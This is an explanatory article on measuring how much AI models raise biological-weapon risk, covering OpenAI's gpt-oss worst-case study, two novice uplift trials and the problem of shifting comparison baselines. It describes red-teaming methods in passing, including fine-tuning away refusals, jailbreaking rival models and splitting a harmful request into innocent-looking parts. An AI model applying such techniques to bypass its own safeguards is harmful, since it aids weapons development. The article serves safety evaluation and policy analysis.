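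Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) counts additional expected harm "relative to a baseline without generative AI". The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace a world-leading specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote gives a world with "access only to the best AI models as of 2023" as an example of what "otherwise" means. The policy names no such year for its lower threshold, which covers known weapons.

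These dates matter because OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. A new model exactly as helpful as GPT-4 might provide uplift over the tools of 2021 but would provide none over the best models of 2023.

### OpenAI's comparisons for gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much the larger one could help someone build a biological weapon by comparing it with several baselines. They tested the released model, a version that no longer refused, and a version that they had also trained on biology and web browsing. The last version represents what a skilled attacker with a large budget might make from the released model.

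OpenAI compared its fine-tuned gpt-oss models with three rival open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking), with its own closed model o3, and with biologists who have PhDs. The rival models show what capabilities an attacker could already download. o3 is a reference point because it is a stronger model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold. The biologists' scores help an evaluator judge whether a model's score is high at all, since every model could be poor at a task.

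On one test, long-form questions about the stages of making a biological threat, the released gpt-oss model scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained it to comply, it could answer questions on all five stages, and the version with biology training scored above the expert baseline of about 20 percent. The rival models also refused, so the researchers used jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around refusals. If they had jailbroken the rivals but left gpt-oss refusing, gpt-oss would have appeared far less capable than models it roughly matched.

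A score of zero can also reflect inability. In simulated attacks on computer networks, gpt-oss never refused but still failed every scenario when it had no hints. Since o3 also failed them all without hints, this test could not show which model was more dangerous.

The table compares the biology-trained version with the other baselines. The expert figures come from the study and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

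| Test | Expert baseline | Against experts | Against o3 | Against the open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form threat questions | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge | 63% (80th percentile) | Above | 1 point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 42% (median) | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

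The choice of expert baseline matters too. On the test of practical knowledge, every model beat the expert at the 80th percentile, but none reached 80 percent, the score from choosing the experts' most common answer to each question. The 1-point lead over o3 is unreliable. The study used a near-final version of gpt-oss, and o3 ranks first on this test in the model card, which used the released version.

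Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models without significantly advancing them. They acknowledge that they didn't give the comparison models the extra training or the same tools, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from those models.

Suppose the fine-tuned gpt-oss scores 60 and a rival open model scores 57 without fine-tuning. The apparent gain from releasing gpt-oss is 3 points. If the same training would raise the rival to 62, the real gain is zero, because an attacker could already do better with the rival. Fine-tuning only gpt-oss therefore makes it look like a bigger advance than it is, which strengthens the conclusion that it added little. The study also underestimates how dangerous the open models of the time already were.

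The researchers tried to partly correct for this by testing Perplexity Deep Research, a product reportedly built by adding browsing to DeepSeek R1. They also ran the released gpt-oss without browsing and compared it with the rivals. On most tests, at least one rival scored as well or nearly as well.

The comparison with o3 may be biased the other way. In biology, the researchers used a non-refusing version of o3 that the public can't access. They treat it as an upper limit on what an attacker could extract from o3 by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. If real attackers extract much less, their existing tools are weaker than this baseline suggests, and a downloadable model of similar ability would add more.

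### Eight weeks in a laboratory

All of these scores describe models working alone. To measure uplift, researchers have to give some people a model and compare them with people who don't have it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues did this in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025 and published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks, each participant worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks used harmless materials to simulate the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no protocols,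 and had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95 percent interval, 0.24 to 2.62).

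This is weak evidence that models don't help. If 6.6 percent of people succeed without models, the upper end of the interval corresponds to about 17 percent succeeding with them, so the result is compatible with models more than doubling the success rate. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

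Results for the separate tasks lean toward a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8 percent succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a significant difference. But attendance could have depended on how well the work was going, so the comparison of all participants is more reliable.

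Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the group with models for 21 of them. Models may therefore help novices get further into a procedure without helping many of them finish it.

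Participants' views are consistent with these results. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to find them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. For DNA assembly, the models often recommended wrong sequences and materials, and novices may not have been able to spot these mistakes.

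### Novices answering questions

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on computer-based work instead. They report in the abstract that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" than novices with only the internet, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

The figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to a little over 17 percent, which is roughly three and a half times as high and a gain of about 12 percentage points. Even with models, the novices got most of the answers wrong.

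The study had 57 participants and used eight sets of tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without models. Results on six of the eight sets come from only these ten people. Because they worked under both conditions, differences in their ability largely cancel out, but another ten people might have used the models better or worse. The other 47 participants, who had scientific backgrounds and programming experience, did longer tasks, each usually doing one task under one condition. They had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

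On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5.1 percent with the internet and 27.7 percent with models, while experts without models scored 22.2 percent. On questions about working with human pathogens, novices scored 10.4 percent with the internet and 41.3 percent with models, and experts scored 31.0 percent. But on a test of molecular biology, experts scored 32.5 percent, higher than the 25.3 percent for novices with models. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so they might have done better with more time.

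Models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. In molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2 percent, nearly twice the score of novices who could consult models. Evaluators who used the model's own score to estimate what novices could do with it would have overestimated here. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions across many subjects, novices with models scored 27.8 percent, higher than the best model's 21.1 percent. That result is less reliable because some participants had found questions from the test online.

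One task shows how much uplift depends on what the comparison group has. For a long virology design problem, both groups received the published paper that described the method. Novices with models scored 53.4 percent and those without scored 58.2 percent, which Zhang, Knight and colleagues treat as about equal. They suggest that the paper removed the need to search the literature, where a model would have helped most. One well-chosen document may therefore help a novice as much as a chatbot does, although the result is less reliable because participants accidentally received an incomplete prompt and some models refused to help.

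### How both results can be right

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. With a starting accuracy of 5 percent, the low end of the second study's interval is about 2.4 times that accuracy, and the high end of the laboratory study's interval is a ratio of 2.62. The intervals just overlap, so chance could explain the gap, but the difference between the tasks is more likely to.

When the task is to answer a question, the model can supply the whole answer and the novice only has to accept it. In a laboratory, the novice still has to keep cells alive and notice when something looks wrong. Here is a simple invented example:

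| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a workable plan | 30% | 90% |
| Carries out a workable plan | 10% | 10% |
| Completes the project | 3% | 9% |

If models triple the share of people with a workable plan, they also triple the share who finish, but most people in both groups still fail. In a trial with 77 people per group, about two would succeed without models and seven with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If 80 percent of the internet group could find a workable plan in eight weeks, models would raise completion only from 8 to 9 percent.

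The laboratory trial is better evidence of what novices could physically do, while the computer-based study is better evidence of how much they could find out or work out on paper. Neither gives an upper limit on what later models can add, because both used models from 2025, which are well behind those of late 2026. Hong and colleagues also caution against treating their results as a worst case, since better tools and more practiced users could change them. On the other hand, their laboratory provided the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

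### When the baseline moves

If evaluators compare each new model with those already available, every release raises the baseline for the next one. In an invented example, novices succeed 10 percent of the time without any model, and a company will release a new model only if it raises their success rate by less than 5 percentage points over the best model already available.

| Release | Success rate with it | Gain over the previous baseline | Gain over no model |
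|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Second | 18% | 4 points | 8 points |
| Third | 22% | 4 points | 12 points |
| Fourth | 26% | 4 points | 16 points |
| Fifth | 30% | 4 points | 20 points |

If each release is compared only with earlier ones, every release can pass even though the success rate has tripled by the fifth. The *International AI Safety Report* compares this to a frog in slowly heating water. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy" to make open-weight releases depend on such comparisons. Each increase in risk is permanent because a company can't recall downloaded weights the way it can withdraw a closed model.

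Evaluations can also miss small increases. Reliably detecting a rise from 10 to 14 percent would take about 1,000 people in each group, more than ten times as many as in the laboratory trial. Automated tests are cheaper, but Wallace and colleagues warn that some of their intervals are several points wide. Each evaluation in a series could correctly find no significant difference from the previous model while the total difference became very large.

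The baseline changed during OpenAI's own study. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and the biosecurity organization SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than an unmodified DeepSeek. Other companies then released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which lowered the estimated marginal risk of gpt-oss. OpenAI added both models to the comparison and found them advanced enough that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly raise the level of open models in biology.

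The moving baseline is the right one for a decision about a single release. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one prevents little harm and gives up its benefits. The *International AI Safety Report* likewise treats marginal risk as important for keeping restrictions proportionate. But the objection still applies to releases taken together, because five companies could each be right that their own release adds little even if the five releases combined add a lot.

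### Fixed baselines and their limits

A fixed baseline shows the total increase across releases. In the example, comparing every release with no model at all would show that the second release exceeds the 5-point limit. The baselines used by OpenAI (2021 tools), Google (a world without generative AI) and Anthropic (2023 models) have this advantage. For the same reason, Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

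Fixed baselines get harder to recreate over time. Hong and colleagues had to block AI tools on the participants' devices and on the network, including the AI summaries in search engines. Even so, four of the 76 people in the internet group reported occasionally using AI tools, though excluding them didn't change the conclusions. A researcher in 2030 would also have to find people whose habits and education AI had not already shaped. Older open-weight models are easier to preserve, since anyone who kept a copy can run the same test on it years later.

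A fixed baseline also doesn't show what releasing a particular model would change. A model could provide large uplift over the tools of 2021 and none over a free model from last month. Evaluators therefore need to compare a new model with a fixed baseline, to measure how much the danger has grown, and with the tools currently available, to measure how much of that growth the developer could still prevent by withholding the model.

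The company frameworks combine marginal risk and human uplift. When companies decide on safeguards, the baseline again changes with what other developers have released. Google considers whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected, in which case its own release probably adds little risk. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

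These conditions would slow a decline in standards but might not stop it. If every company only has to stay a little above the least careful one, all of them can lower their safeguards whenever that company does. The condition on overall risk could prevent this, but only if OpenAI measures it from a fixed point and not from the situation after the other company's release.

Anthropic made a related change to its policy. Earlier versions committed it to keeping the absolute risk of its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. The current policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace of development and the world could become less safe. That may be true, but it makes a company's obligations depend partly on its competitors'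 behavior, which is what critics of the moving baseline worry about.

### Evaluations in late 2026

By 2026, developers were using human trials alongside automated tests. In April, Anthropic reported two uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biology scenario, along with expert testing and automated evaluations.

Some thresholds involve no comparison with existing tools. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. One way to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A model that can do this crosses the threshold even if a competitor's model can do it too, so the threshold doesn't shift as existing tools improve.

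Evaluators also have to specify which version of a model people will get. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) describes one model released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. A test of what training put into the model would produce the same result for both, but an uplift trial could produce different results because novices can use only the knowledge that the safeguards let through.

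The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models. It also warns that a comparison made on release day can't establish how much harm an open-weight model might eventually do, since others can fine-tune it afterwards. It proposes explicit triggers for repeating the comparison, and the most intensive testing for open-weight releases that exceed the best closed models.
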